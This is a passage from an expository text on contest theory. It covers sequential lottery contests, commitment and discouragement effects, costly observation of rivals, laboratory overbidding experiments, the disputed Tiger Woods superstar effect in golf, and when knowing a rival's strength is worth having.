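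Here each player fights more when the other does, even though the two are equal. When one player fights, the other can add less to output and so has less to lose by fighting too. A leader therefore commits to less fighting, about 0.39, and the follower responds with 0.47. The leader's expected payoff is 0.256 and the follower's is 0.311. Both do better than if they moved together, but each would rather the other went first, and the timing game has two equilibria, one with each player leading. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi show that there is never a unique sequential equilibrium when the shrinking prize is the only cost of effort. When effort also has a private cost, the players may choose to move together, or the favourite may lead.

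### Three or more players

The case for overcommitting is stronger with more than two players. Dixit found that any player should overcommit if no rival is an odds-on favourite, meaning one who wins more than half the time. Under that condition, each rival in a lottery contest reduces their effort when other players increase theirs.

For lottery contests, the condition is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose player 1 leads and players 2 and 3 follow together. Each follower's best response satisfies X − x_i = c_i·X², where X is total effort, and adding the two conditions gives

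X + x_1 = (c_2 + c_3)·X².

At the simultaneous equilibrium, an extra unit of effort by player 1 reduces the followers' combined effort, and so raises X by less than one unit, exactly when c_1 < c_2 + c_3. Player 1 takes part under the same condition, so every active player should overcommit. With marginal costs of 1, 1.5 and 2, an extra unit of effort by the weakest player reduces the other two's combined effort by 0.18, even though the strongest player wins 5/9 of the time. The reduction is 0.40 for an extra unit by the middle player and 0.53 for one by the strongest.

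With two players, the same calculation compares only c_1 and c_2, which recovers Dixit's distinction between favourite and underdog. An underdog gains by holding back only in two-player contests.

### Long sequences

Contests can also have several rounds of leaders and followers. Hinnosaar studies identical players who arrive in any number of groups, with each group seeing the total effort of everyone before it. The usual way to solve such a game is to find the last mover's best response, substitute it into the previous mover's problem, and continue backwards, but the formulas become unmanageable by the third player.

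Hinnosaar instead works with the inverse, asking what the running total must have been before each move for the contest to end with a total effort of X. If three players with a marginal cost of 1 move one at a time for a prize of 1, the third player's best response turns a running total of X_2 into √X_2. A final total of X therefore requires X_2 = X².

The second player, who sees the first player's effort X_1, can bring about any feasible final total X by exerting X² − X_1. The resulting payoff is

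(X² − X_1)·(1/X − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to X equal to zero gives X_1 = X²(2X − 1). The first player then chooses X to maximise X²(2X − 1)(1/X − 1), which simplifies to X(2X − 1)(1 − X) and is largest at X = 0.789. Working forwards from this value gives each player's effort. The table compares this contest with other orderings of the same three players.

| Order of moves | Efforts | Payoffs | Total effort |
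|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.222, 0.222, 0.222 | 0.111, 0.111, 0.111 | 0.667 |
| One, then two | 0.375, 0.188, 0.188 | 0.125, 0.063, 0.063 | 0.750 |
| Two, then one | 0.281, 0.281, 0.188 | 0.094, 0.094, 0.063 | 0.750 |
| One at a time | 0.359, 0.263, 0.167 | 0.096, 0.070, 0.045 | 0.789 |

Hinnosaar proves that, within each contest, earlier movers exert more effort and earn more than later ones, for any number of players. But the first mover can earn less than it would if everyone moved simultaneously. With three players, each earns 0.111 in the simultaneous contest. A leader with two simultaneous followers earns 0.125, but when all three move in turn, the second player also overcommits and the first earns only 0.096.

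Each disclosure of effort raises total effort. A player whose effort later players will see has an extra reason to work, because more effort discourages those players, but they cut back by less than the earlier player adds. A player's payoff is their effort times (1/X − 1), where X is total effort, so they would keep raising their effort if doing so left X unchanged. They stop only when X rises fast enough that the fall in (1/X − 1) offsets the gain from more effort.

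The middle rows of the table have the same total, and Hinnosaar shows that, in general, rearranging the groups doesn't change total effort. Total effort depends on how many observations of other players there are, including indirect ones, in which one player sees the effort of a second who has seen that of a third. For a given number of disclosures, groups of equal size produce the most effort. Four players exert a total of 0.75 if all move together, 0.833 if one leads and three follow, 0.854 if they move in two pairs, and 0.908 if they move one at a time.

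These differences become large as the number of players grows. Hinnosaar calculates that five players moving in turn exert more total effort than 24 moving simultaneously, and 14 in turn more than 16,000 simultaneously. An organiser who wants more research effort should therefore publish each team's effort as it happens, while a regulator who regards lobbying as waste should keep lobbying efforts hidden. This advice assumes identical players. In the two-player example with costs of 1 and 1.5, letting the favourite see the underdog's effort reduces total effort from 0.4 to 0.333.

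The many-player results also change who wants to go first. If everyone gains by overcommitting and loses when others do, nobody has a reason to wait. Baik and Lee (2024), in *Three-player contests with a potential inactive player*, report a 2022 result by Baik and colleagues that three moderately unequal players all choose to act early, and so move simultaneously. Baik and Lee study the case where the third player is so weak that they would stay out of a simultaneous contest, and compare that player's position with Ross Perot's in the 1992 American presidential election.

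If the third player is weak enough, the second strongest player acts early and the strongest waits, as in the two-player contest. But a third player who exerts no effort in the simultaneous contest can still change who acts early. Suppose a player with a marginal cost of 2.6 joins two players with marginal costs of 1 and 1.5. When all three move together, the newcomer exerts no effort and the original underdog expects a payoff of 0.16. If the underdog and the newcomer both act early and the favourite waits, early effort is low enough that the newcomer takes part, exerting 0.013. The underdog's payoff drops to 0.149, so the underdog would rather wait and move with the favourite. If the newcomer's marginal cost is 2.9 instead, the underdog gets 0.163 by acting early and is willing to do so.

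### When looking costs something

All these results assume that followers see earlier efforts accurately and for free. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, let the follower decide whether to pay to see the leader's effort. They find that commitment then has no value in a wide class of contests, including the lottery contest, however small the cost.

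Suppose the favourite moves first and is expected to exert 0.375. In equilibrium players predict each other correctly, so the underdog already knows this effort and would waste money by paying to observe it. The favourite can predict that the underdog won't look and will therefore exert 0.125 whatever the favourite does. Against 0.125, the favourite's best effort is only 0.229, and the underdog can predict that too. The only efforts consistent with this reasoning are best responses to each other, 0.24 for the favourite and 0.16 for the underdog, the same as if the two had moved simultaneously.

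The favourite could give the underdog a reason to look by being unpredictable. Randomising does rescue commitment in games with a limited list of possible actions, as Morgan and Várdy note, because a leader can be indifferent between two of them. It fails here because the favourite always has a single best effort. If the underdog looks with probability q and otherwise exerts y, the favourite expects

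q·(√(1.5x) − x) + (1 − q)·(x/(x + y) − x)

from an effort x that leaves the underdog willing to compete. Both parts rise and then fall, with a slope that only decreases, so their weighted average has one peak. The favourite prefers that effort to any mixture, which makes the favourite predictable again.

Morgan and Várdy extend the result to players who choose when to act. Even if everyone can see for free that a rival has acted, a small cost of finding out how much effort the rival made restores the simultaneous outcome. This undermines the timing arguments of Baik and Shogren and of Leininger. Morgan and Várdy take this as a new justification for modelling lobbying as a simultaneous contest, since a group may easily learn that its opponent has hired lobbyists but must do research to learn how much lobbying they are doing.

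The argument relies heavily on the follower being able to predict the leader exactly. A follower who is unsure of the leader's costs can learn something by observing the leader, and Morgan and Várdy cite a 1999 paper by Maggi in which a leader's private information may restore the value of commitment. An organiser can also solve the problem by publishing efforts, as in Hinnosaar's contests, so nobody has to pay to see them.

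### When the follower sees performance

The conclusion changes in a rank-order tournament where the follower can pay to see the leader's performance. In a long-jump competition, for example, the second athlete sees how far the first one jumped but not how hard they tried. Looking always has some value because the follower can't predict the leader's luck, even if they can predict the leader's effort perfectly.

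For example, suppose that luck is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the prize is 1 and effort x costs x²/2. Even if the follower expects the leader to exert 0.3, luck could put the leader's performance well above or below that. The follower's best effort is 0.40 if the leader performs at 0.3, but only 0.03 if the leader performs at 2.3, because catching up is then almost hopeless. If the leader performs at −1.7, the follower is nearly certain to win and the best effort is 0.08. A follower who didn't observe the leader's performance would have to choose one effort for all these cases.

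The follower looks as long as looking costs less than it saves. The leader's effort then influences what the follower sees and therefore does. Morgan and Várdy conclude that, for a small enough cost, the sequential tournament has the same equilibrium as if looking were free, so moving first keeps whatever value it had. In a simultaneous contest, it makes no difference whether a model starts from efforts and probabilities or from noisy performance, provided the winning probabilities are the same. When one player moves first, however, it matters a great deal whether the other player can see effort or only noisy performance.

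### Signals of adjustable precision

In Morgan and Várdy's model, the follower either sees the leader's effort perfectly or learns nothing. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse argues that commitment fails because of this all-or-nothing choice. His follower instead chooses a precision τ between 0 and 1, much as a defendant who hires investigators before a trial can decide how thorough they should be. With probability τ, the follower's signal is the leader's true effort. Otherwise it is a random draw from the efforts the leader might have chosen, and the follower can't tell which it received. Higher precision costs more, and the follower can't afford perfect precision.

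If the leader always chooses the same effort, the follower again buys no information and the players end up in the simultaneous equilibrium. But Pelosse claims that a leading favourite can do better by randomising between the effort that would be best under perfect observation and a slightly higher one. The follower then has something to learn and, if information is cheap enough, buys some. Because the signal is imperfect, the follower always allows for the higher effort and eases off more than if they saw the lower one clearly. According to Pelosse, the favourite therefore earns more than if the follower observed their effort perfectly.

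The favourite will randomise only if both efforts earn the same. In the example with costs of 1 and 1.5, the lower effort is 0.375. It earns 0.375 when the underdog sees it clearly, which is the most that any visible effort can earn. It earns more when the underdog sometimes mistakes it for the higher effort, because the underdog then exerts less effort. The higher effort would earn less than 0.375 even if the underdog saw it clearly, and less still if the underdog sometimes mistook it for the lower one. The favourite would therefore always choose the lower effort, the underdog would stop paying for signals, and Morgan and Várdy's argument would apply again.

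For this step, Pelosse's proof relies on a continuity argument that the two efforts earn the same at some distance from each other. But the comparison above holds at any distance, because the underdog's best response keeps falling as the favourite's effort rises above 0.375, until it reaches zero. This mixture doesn't restore the value of commitment in the lottery contest, though adjustable precision may still matter in other settings.

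## Evidence from laboratories and sport

In a laboratory, experimenters choose the prize, the cost of effort and the contest success function, so they can calculate the equilibrium and compare it with what people do. Effort is usually money that subjects spend from an endowment to raise their chances of winning. In sport, the contestants are experts and the prizes are large, but researchers have to infer effort from scores and times.

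### Overspending

The first laboratory test of the lottery contest, by Millner and Pratt in 1989, came close to the theory. Pairs of subjects competed for $8, and each spent $2.24 on average, compared with $2 in equilibrium (Sheremeta 2014, *Behavior in Contests*). Later experiments found a much larger excess. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta 2013) reports a median excess of 72 percent across the experiments reviewed. In some experiments subjects spent so much that they lost money on average.

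Subjects' efforts also vary far more than the theory predicts. In equilibrium, equal players all choose the same effort, but subjects choose everything from zero to the full value of the prize, and the same person's effort may change a good deal from one round to the next.

Mistaken beliefs about rivals could explain some of the excess. Sheremeta thinks this unlikely, because a player's best response is highest when the opponent plays the equilibrium effort, so any other belief should lead to less effort. That is true of two equal players but not of larger groups. With four players and a prize of 120, equilibrium effort is 22.5 each, but someone who expects the other three to exert only 30 between them should exert 30. Still, beliefs can't explain average efforts above a quarter of the prize, which some experiments find, because the best response in a lottery contest is never higher than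 that, whatever the others do.

One explanation Sheremeta favours is that people enjoy winning. If winning is worth w on top of the prize V, equilibrium effort with n equal players rises to (n − 1)(V + w)/n². In a 2010 experiment, he had groups of four compete for a prize of 120 over 30 rounds, then asked them to compete once more for a prize of zero. More than 40 percent still spent money, though some of them may have been confused. Subjects who spent more on the prize of zero had also tended to spend more on the real one, but the correlation was only 0.31.

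People may also want to do better than their rivals. Mago and colleagues, whose work Sheremeta describes, estimated that 67 percent of their subjects cared about relative earnings and that 51 percent got some pleasure from winning itself.

Mistakes also tend to raise effort, because there is more room to err above the equilibrium than below it. A subject who picked an effort at random between zero and the prize would average half the prize. Sheremeta tested this in 2011 by capping effort at either 60 or 40 in a four-player contest with an equilibrium of 22.5. Random choice would give averages of 30 and 20, and the subjects averaged 29.3 and 21.0. Average effort was therefore above the equilibrium with the higher cap and slightly below it with the lower one. But a cap also restrains people who are very keen to win, so the result doesn't show that mistakes are the only cause of excess effort.

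Economists have also suggested that people overspend because they misjudge probabilities. Baharad and Nitzan showed theoretically in 2008 that the distortions described by prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks, can cause this.

### Changing the prize rule and the costs

Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, investigated which features of an experiment encourage overspending. At the University of East Anglia, 144 students played 30 contests each, in groups of four that changed every round, for a prize worth 80. In half the sessions a lottery decided who got the whole prize. In the other half each player received a share of the prize equal to the chance they would have had of winning the lottery. Effort e cost either e or e²/30. The equilibrium effort is 15 in all four versions, so any difference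 in effort between them must come from something the standard theory leaves out.

The table gives average effort, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Cost of effort | Lottery for the whole prize | Prize shared in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| e | 26.2 (24.1) | 23.0 (20.0) |
| e²/30 | 29.0 (18.6) | 17.7 (8.6) |

In the ordinary lottery contest, average effort was 26.2, above the 20 (a quarter of the prize) that is the most any belief about rivals could justify. Effort came closest to equilibrium when subjects shared the prize and had rising marginal costs. Sharing lowered effort significantly only when marginal costs were rising, but it made efforts less varied under both cost rules.

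Rising marginal costs did not restrain effort in the lottery. Under the cost rule e²/30, an effort above 49 costs more than the prize is worth, and subjects largely stopped choosing such efforts. But small efforts became cheaper, with an effort of 10 costing 3.3 instead of 10. With constant marginal costs, 8 of the 36 subjects in the lottery had in effect dropped out by the second half of the session. With rising costs, most subjects chose efforts between 20 and 30, and average spending was 39.4 for a prize worth 20 per person.

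Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that rising costs may explain why experiments on rank-order tournaments find almost no overspending. Their own data make this doubtful, because those tournaments award the prize to one winner and leave part of the result to luck, much like the lottery with rising costs, where overspending was worst. Two earlier experiments on Tullock contests also found little or no overspending, and Chowdhury and colleagues explain this more convincingly by noting that those experiments divided the prize instead of drawing a winner.

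It remains unclear why sharing helps, because the experiment changed three things at once. Sharing removed the pleasure of being the sole winner and the risk of the draw, and it showed subjects directly how their effort affected their earnings.

### Unequal players in the laboratory

Sheremeta cites four experiments, published between 2009 and 2014, that support the discouragement effect. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) report a similar effect in a race with several rounds, where paired subjects invested in research until one reached a target. Average effort was highest when the two were level, lower for a player who was ahead, and lowest for one who was behind. This pattern resembles the hump-shaped best response, although players in a race must also consider later rounds.

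### Does the favourite overcommit?

Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, tested Dixit's predictions. Favourites who moved first exerted more effort than in the simultaneous equilibrium, as Dixit predicted, and underdogs often chose the best response to that effort. Total spending was also significantly higher than in the simultaneous equilibrium, as theory predicts when the favourite leads.

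Subjects in so many contests spend more than the equilibrium amount that a favourite who does so is weak evidence of strategy. The underdogs' replies are better evidence, because an underdog who simply liked to spend would not cut back. Letting the underdog move first would be a sharper test, since Dixit predicts that the underdog will then spend less than in the simultaneous contest, whereas subjects usually spend too much.

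Contest experiments with sequential moves are rare. In *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista count nine papers on the subject among the 231 references in a 2015 survey of contest experiments by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta. In their experiment, 176 students at the University of South Carolina played 30 rounds of a two-player lottery contest in fixed roles. In one version, played by 56 of the students, both players knew how much the prize was worth to each of them. These values were drawn separately between 100 and 900, so the leader was sometimes the favourite and sometimes the underdog.

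Leaders seem to have followed a simple rule of spending about half of what the prize was worth to them. The best commitment depends on the rival's value, which this rule leaves out. The table compares the rule with the theory when the prize is worth 600 to one player and 400 to the other.

| Leader | Simultaneous equilibrium | Best commitment | Half of own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite (600) | 144 | 225 | 300 |
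| Underdog (400) | 96 | 67 | 200 |

Against a follower who best responds, spending half the prize lowers the favourite's expected payoff only from 225 to 220, but lowers the underdog's from 67 to 31. This habit looks like the overcommitment Dixit predicts when the favourite leads, but contradicts his prediction when the underdog leads. Brookins and colleagues did not include a simultaneous version, so their experiment can't show whether underdogs who lead spend less than the same people would if both players chose at once.

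Followers overspent too, although their problem was easier because they could see the leader's effort before choosing their own. In the version where the prize was worth 500 to both players, leaders spent an average of 251 in the last 15 rounds and followers spent 208, while the best response to 251 is about 103. Followers often either gave up almost entirely or matched the leader's effort, sometimes slightly exceeding it. An earlier experiment by Weimann, Yang and Vogt, which Brookins and colleagues describe, had a similar result. Its leaders could profitably have driven the follower out, but some were very timid, and some followers spent so much in response that both sides could expect to lose money.

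With two equal players, theory predicts no advantage from going first. Brookins and colleagues found no significant difference between the payoffs of leaders and followers when both valued the prize equally. Fonseca found in 2009 that equal players spent about the same whether they moved at the same time or in turn.

### Three players in sequence

The theory makes stronger predictions for three players. Hinnosaar showed that each disclosure of effort should raise total effort and that earlier movers should exert more than later ones. *Contests with sequential moves* (Nelson and Ryvkin, 2025) tested these predictions with 333 students at Florida State University, who played 25 rounds for a prize of 240. Each session used one of the four possible orders of moves, and students kept the same role throughout. The table shows how much effort first movers exerted in the last five rounds.

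| Order of moves | Equilibrium effort of first movers | Observed effort |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 53 | 80 |
| One, then two | 90 | 80 |
| Two, then one | 68 | 68 |
| One at a time | 86 | 60 |

When all three players moved simultaneously, they spent 50 percent more than predicted, which used up the whole value of the prize. Leaders in the sequential contests spent no more than players in the simultaneous contest, and leaders in the fully sequential contest spent significantly less. The last movers should have spent less, but they spent significantly more than predicted in every sequential contest. As a result, total effort fell as the number of stages rose, the reverse of Hinnosaar's prediction. This trend is statistically significant, especially in the last five rounds (p = 0.011), although most differences between pairs of move orders are not individually significant.

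Nelson and Ryvkin think that leaders learned to be cautious from how followers responded. They estimated how followers replied to different efforts in the first 20 rounds, then calculated a leader's best effort against those replies. For a leader who enjoys winning as much as subjects in the simultaneous contest seemed to, the best efforts are 72, 83 and 82 in the three sequential contests, in the order of the table. The observed efforts of 80, 68 and 60 do not differ significantly from these, but the estimates are very imprecise. For a leader who cares only about money, the best efforts would be 40, 48 and 37, so leaders were still too aggressive by that standard.

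Followers may have matched the leader's effort because they disliked earning less, wanted to punish aggression, or didn't know what else to do. The experiment was not designed to separate these motives. It does suggest that committing to high effort can fail in practice, because it helps only if the rival backs down, and many people don't.

### Golfers facing Tiger Woods

The best-known field study of discouragement concerns Tiger Woods, who dominated professional golf in the early 2000s. In *Quitters Never Win*, Brown (2011) compared other golfers' scores in tournaments with and without him. Their scores were worse when he played, on average by about 0.2 strokes in the first round and 0.8 over the whole tournament. The estimates for the highest-ranked players were larger, at 0.6 and 1.4 strokes. *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) reports Brown's calculation that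 Woods earned about $6 million more between 1999 and 2006 because his rivals played worse.

Prize money gives golfers a plausible reason to try less hard against Woods. The winner of a tournament on the PGA Tour, the main American men's circuit, receives 18 percent of the prize money, the runner-up 10.8 percent and the player in 70th place only 0.2 percent. If Woods were certain to win, the others would be competing for 10.8 percent at most. The best of them would lose the most, which fits the larger estimates for highly ranked players.

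Brown used scores as a proxy for effort, but other things also affect scores. Woods chose which tournaments to enter, and Connolly and Rendleman, in *What it Takes to Win on the PGA TOUR*, note that he tended to play in those with the strongest fields. If he also preferred difficult courses, everyone's scores would be worse when he played. Using data from 1999 to 2006, Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, calculate that, before any controls, highly ranked players took 6.0 more strokes per tournament when Woods played. After they control for the course, the weather, the prize money and the quality of the field, the gap falls to about 1.1 strokes. Small errors in those controls could therefore account for much of the remaining gap.

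Brown's best answer is that the effect depended on how well Woods was playing. She told Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, that his presence made no difference when he was in a slump. The difficulty of a course doesn't depend on his form, so it wouldn't explain this pattern. She also found no sign that rivals took more risks or that media attention caused the effect.

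Alternatively, Woods may have intimidated or distracted the players near him. *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods and Does Phil Mickelson Really Choke?* (2008) finds that players paired with him between 1998 and 2001 scored 0.46 strokes per round worse than normal, while his effect on the rest of the field was small. This would be a loss of concentration, not a decision to save effort. But in 2009 Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo used the tour's nearly random pairing of players and found that playing alongside Woods did not make scores worse.

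### The dispute over Brown's result

In *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars* (2014), Connolly and Rendleman re-examined Brown's analysis and concluded that a corrected version gives no evidence of a superstar effect. According to Babington and colleagues, the critics' main objections were that Brown had left out some tournaments and that her standard errors did not allow for conditions that affect everyone in a tournament.

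The second objection matters because all the players in a tournament face the same greens and hole positions. If these are harder than the controls allow for, all the scores go up. A hundred poor scores from one tournament may then be little better as evidence than one, and an analysis that treats them as separate observations will look more precise than it is. Brown had reported that other ways of grouping the errors gave similar results.

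Babington and colleagues repeated the analysis and extended it to women's golf and to men's and women's alpine skiing. They chose sports in which each athlete performs alone and one person clearly dominated: Annika Sörenstam in golf, and Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn in skiing. The table shows their estimates of how a star's presence affected highly ranked rivals. Positive numbers mean a worse result, and the standard errors account for shared conditions and each athlete's form during the season.

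| Star and event | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Woods, first round | 0.68 strokes | 0.35 |
| Woods, whole tournament | 1.09 strokes | 1.03 |
| Sörenstam, first round | 0.12 strokes | 0.43 |
| Sörenstam, whole tournament | −0.57 strokes | 0.93 |
| Maier, downhill | 1.28 seconds | 2.16 |
| Vonn, downhill | −0.93 seconds | 3.55 |

Babington and colleagues conclude that there is little robust evidence of a superstar effect anywhere. That conclusion is a little too strong for Woods. The first-round estimate is just short of significance at the 5 percent level, and it is significant in the smaller set of tournaments that they built to match Brown's. The estimate for the whole tournament is close to Brown's but far less certain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one stroke better to three strokes worse, which includes both Brown's estimate and zero.

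Women's golf and skiing are a useful check because discouragement should have been at least as strong there. Sörenstam won 72 tournaments in her best years, compared with 31 for her closest rival. Skiing usually paid only the top ten, with about a third of the money going to the winner. The estimates for women's golf do not support Brown's finding, while those for skiing are too imprecise to be of much use, with standard errors of two or three seconds in races that last less than two minutes.

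One skiing result survived all the checks. In men's downhill races with Maier, lower-ranked skiers were 5 percentage points less likely to drop out, and unranked skiers 8 points less likely. Babington and colleagues suggest that weaker athletes may benefit from competing with a star. But the same skiers' times were, if anything, about two seconds slower. If skiers with no chance of winning took fewer risks, that could also explain why more of them finished and why their times were slower.

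### Tennis and Olympic races

Tennis is closer than golf to the two-player models, but effort is harder to separate from ability. The number of games an underdog wins depends on how well both players play, so a heavy defeat may mean that the underdog gave up or that the favourite was much better. Partly to avoid such interactions, Babington and colleagues studied only sports where athletes perform one at a time.

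Olympic races offer objective times and very large differences in ability. Boyd and Boyd (1995), in *Strategic behaviour in contests*, took up Dixit's subject with evidence from the 1992 Barcelona Games. Bach, Gürtler and Prinz (2009), in *Incentive Effects in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Competitors*, examined 442 rowing performances at Sydney in 2000 to see whether uneven fields reduce effort. Race times are an ambiguous measure of effort, however, because a favourite who slows down in a heat may be responding to weak opponents or saving energy for the final. A fast start is also not quite the commitment that Dixit had in mind, since the leader can slow down later and rivals see only the pace, not the effort needed to maintain it.

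### Direction and size

Sheremeta finds that most laboratory studies support the theory's predictions about what raises or lowers effort, but not its predictions about how much effort people make. A taste for winning could explain both findings. If everyone values winning itself at w, on top of a common prize V, all efforts in a lottery contest rise by the same factor, (V + w)/V. Effort is then always higher than the theory predicts, but a weaker rival still lowers it and a larger prize still raises it. When players value the prize differently, the same bonus brings their total values proportionally closer. Values of 600 and 400 become 800 and 600 with a bonus of 200, which cuts the favourite's chance of winning from 60 to 57 percent, so discouragement should be somewhat milder than it would be with the prizes alone.

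The same reasoning doesn't explain why the prediction about long sequences failed. Nelson and Ryvkin estimate that their subjects valued winning itself at about half the prize. That would raise every predicted effort by half, so the fully sequential contest would still have the highest total. In the experiment, total effort declined as stages were added. Laboratory results support the direction of Dixit's prediction for favourites who lead, but the evidence that underdogs who lead hold back is much weaker. In golf, the estimates for Woods mostly have the sign that discouragement predicts, but their size remains uncertain.

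## What it is worth to know a rival's strength

Most of the models so far assume that contestants know each other's costs. In practice they may have to find out, and finding out may not benefit them. Someone who makes a decision alone can't lose by learning more, because they can always ignore what they learn. The same is true in a contest if the rival never hears of the discovery. The rival's effort stays the same, and the player can still choose the effort they would have chosen without the information.

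A rival who knows that a player has learned their strength expects the player to act on it, and changes their own effort in response. This change can lower the player's expected payoff by more than the knowledge raises it. The *value of information*, here the change in a player's expected payoff from learning a rival's strength, can therefore be negative.

### An incumbent and a newcomer

Suppose an incumbent firm competes with a newcomer in a lottery contest for a prize of 1. Everyone knows the incumbent's marginal cost, c_I. The newcomer's marginal cost, c, is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only the newcomer knows which.

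If the incumbent exerts x_I, the newcomer's best response brings total effort to √(x_I/c), so the newcomer's own effort is y = √(x_I/c) − x_I. The incumbent's marginal gain from effort, y/(x_I + y)², then works out as √(c/x_I) − c. Like Alan when he didn't know Bob's cost, the incumbent sets the average of this gain over the two possible costs equal to its own marginal cost. Writing E for the average,

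E[√c]/√x_I − E[c] = c_I,

which gives

√x_I = E[√c] / (c_I + E[c]).

The formula holds if both types of newcomer exert some effort, as they do in the cases below. Here E[√c] is 1.207 and E[c] is 1.5. An incumbent with a cost of 1.2 exerts effort of 0.200, and one with a cost of 1.7 exerts 0.142. The incumbent beats a newcomer of cost c with probability √(c·x_I), so its expected payoff is √x_I·E[√c] − c_I·x_I.

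If the incumbent learns the newcomer's cost c and the newcomer knows this, the two play an ordinary contest with known costs. The incumbent's expected payoff is then the average of (c/(c_I + c))² over the two values of c. If the incumbent learns c secretly, the newcomer still chooses its effort as if the incumbent were uninformed, and the incumbent chooses its best response to that effort.

| Incumbent's cost | Payoff if uninformed | Payoff if it learns secretly | Payoff if it learns openly |
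|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2998 | 0.2999 | 0.2986 |
| 1.7 | 0.2134 | 0.2136 | 0.2147 |

Secretly learning the newcomer's strength helps both the stronger and the weaker incumbent, but only slightly. Learning it openly hurts the stronger incumbent and helps the weaker one much more than learning it secretly would. A weaker incumbent should therefore make sure the newcomer knows that the incumbent has done this research.

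The stronger incumbent has the opposite problem, because it has to convince the newcomer that it is ignorant. If it could look secretly for free, it would, because that would raise its payoff from 0.2998 to 0.2999. The newcomer would expect this, and the incumbent's payoff would fall to 0.2986. But the gain from a secret look is so small that a cost of just over 0.0001 is enough to make the incumbent's ignorance believable.

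### Ignorance as a weak form of commitment

The next table compares the incumbent's effort in each case with the effort it would commit to if it knew the newcomer's cost and could move first.

| Incumbent's cost | Newcomer's cost | Effort if uninformed | Effort if openly informed | Best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.207 | 0.174 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.195 | 0.347 |
| 1.7 | 1 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.087 |
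| 1.7 | 2 | 0.142 | 0.146 | 0.173 |

An incumbent with a cost of 1.2 is the underdog against the strong newcomer and would like to commit to less effort. Against the weak newcomer it is the favourite and would like to commit to more. If it doesn't know which newcomer it faces, it has to choose one effort for both, which is lower than it would choose against a known strong newcomer and higher than against a known weak one. Both types of newcomer ease off in response. For an incumbent with a cost of 1.7, not knowing the newcomer's type shifts its effort in the wrong direction in both cases, and both types work harder.

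The difference arises because an informed player works hardest against the rival closest to it in strength. For the first incumbent this is the strong newcomer, and for the second it is the weak one. The switch comes where an informed incumbent would exert the same effort against both:

1/(c_I + 1)² = 2/(c_I + 2)².

Taking square roots gives c_I + 2 = √2·(c_I + 1), so c_I = √2, or about 1.41, which is the geometric mean of 1 and 2. An incumbent with this cost exerts effort of 0.172 against either newcomer, whether or not it knows which one it faces, so the information is worth nothing to it.

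Denter and Sisak (2010), in *Where Ignorance is Bliss, 'tis Folly to be Wise*, obtained this result in a model where strength is the value placed on the prize. They prove that when the two types are equally likely and the incumbent's strength lies between them, the geometric mean always separates incumbents who want to know the newcomer's type from those who don't. Before the newcomer learns its own type, it always has the same preference as the incumbent about whether the incumbent should be informed, because both gain when competition is less intense. In the example with c_I = 1.2, the newcomer's expected payoff is 0.2205 against an uninformed incumbent and 0.2191 against an informed one.

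*Where Ignorance is Bliss, 'tis Folly to be Wise* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2011) applies the argument to laws that require lobbyists to disclose details of their business. It concludes that under mild conditions such laws make lobbying more wasteful.

Ignorance has a mixed effect on an incumbent stronger than both types of newcomer. Such an incumbent would like to commit to more effort against either type. Ignorance raises its effort against the weak type, which helps it, but lowers its effort against the strong type, which hurts it. With newcomer costs of 1 and 2, ignorance is still better on balance unless the incumbent's own cost, c_I, is below about 0.28. Denter and Sisak also warn that ignorance can hurt the incumbent when the odds are uneven. In one example, an incumbent with a cost of 1 faces a newcomer whose cost is 100 with probability 0.95 and 1 otherwise. The uninformed incumbent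 exerts effort of only 0.0099, which is far too little if the newcomer turns out to be its equal. Its expected payoff is 0.940, compared with 0.944 if it is openly informed.

The amounts at stake are also small. When the incumbent's cost is 1.2, not knowing the newcomer's cost is worth 0.4 percent of the incumbent's payoff. If the newcomer's possible costs are 1 and 4 and the incumbent's is 1.5, it is worth 2 percent. Laboratory subjects' efforts vary so much that either effect would be hard to detect in an experiment.

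Ignorance no longer has any value when there is no noise. In an all-pay auction, an openly informed incumbent with a cost of 1.2 earns nothing against the strong newcomer. The weak newcomer never exerts more than 1/2, so the incumbent earns 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4 against it. The informed incumbent therefore averages 0.2, while an uninformed one expects only 0.15. Denter and Sisak explain that moving first has no advantage in an all-pay auction, so ignorance cannot help by serving as a substitute for commitment. The two sides also no longer agree, because the strong newcomer's expected payoff falls from 0.29 to 0.17 when the incumbent learns its type.

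### When both sides have private information

In many contests neither side knows how strong the other is. Suppose each of two players has a marginal cost of 1 with probability q and 2 otherwise, independently of the other, and knows only their own. Each type's marginal gain, p(1 − p)/x, where p is its chance of winning, must on average equal its marginal cost, so in equilibrium

c·x = E[p(1 − p)].

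A player's spending therefore equals the average closeness, p(1 − p), of the contests they might be in. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, no player exerts more effort than 1/(4c), which is what they would choose against a rival known to be their equal. *Rent-seeking contests with incomplete information* (Fey, 2008) finds this in a numerical solution for costs spread evenly over a range. *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information* (Wasser, 2010) proves it for two players and any distribution of costs.

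When q is one half, each type meets its own kind half the time. Both types therefore spend the same amount, so the strong type exerts twice as much effort and beats the weak type with probability 2/3. Each type spends ½ × 1/4 + ½ × 2/9 = 0.236, so the strong type's effort is 0.236 and the weak type's is 0.118. If both costs were public, a strong player would exert 0.25 against an equal and 0.222 against a weak rival, which also averages 0.236. The weak type's average effort would also be unchanged. Making the costs public changes effort in particular contests but does not change average effort, the chances of winning or the expected payoffs.

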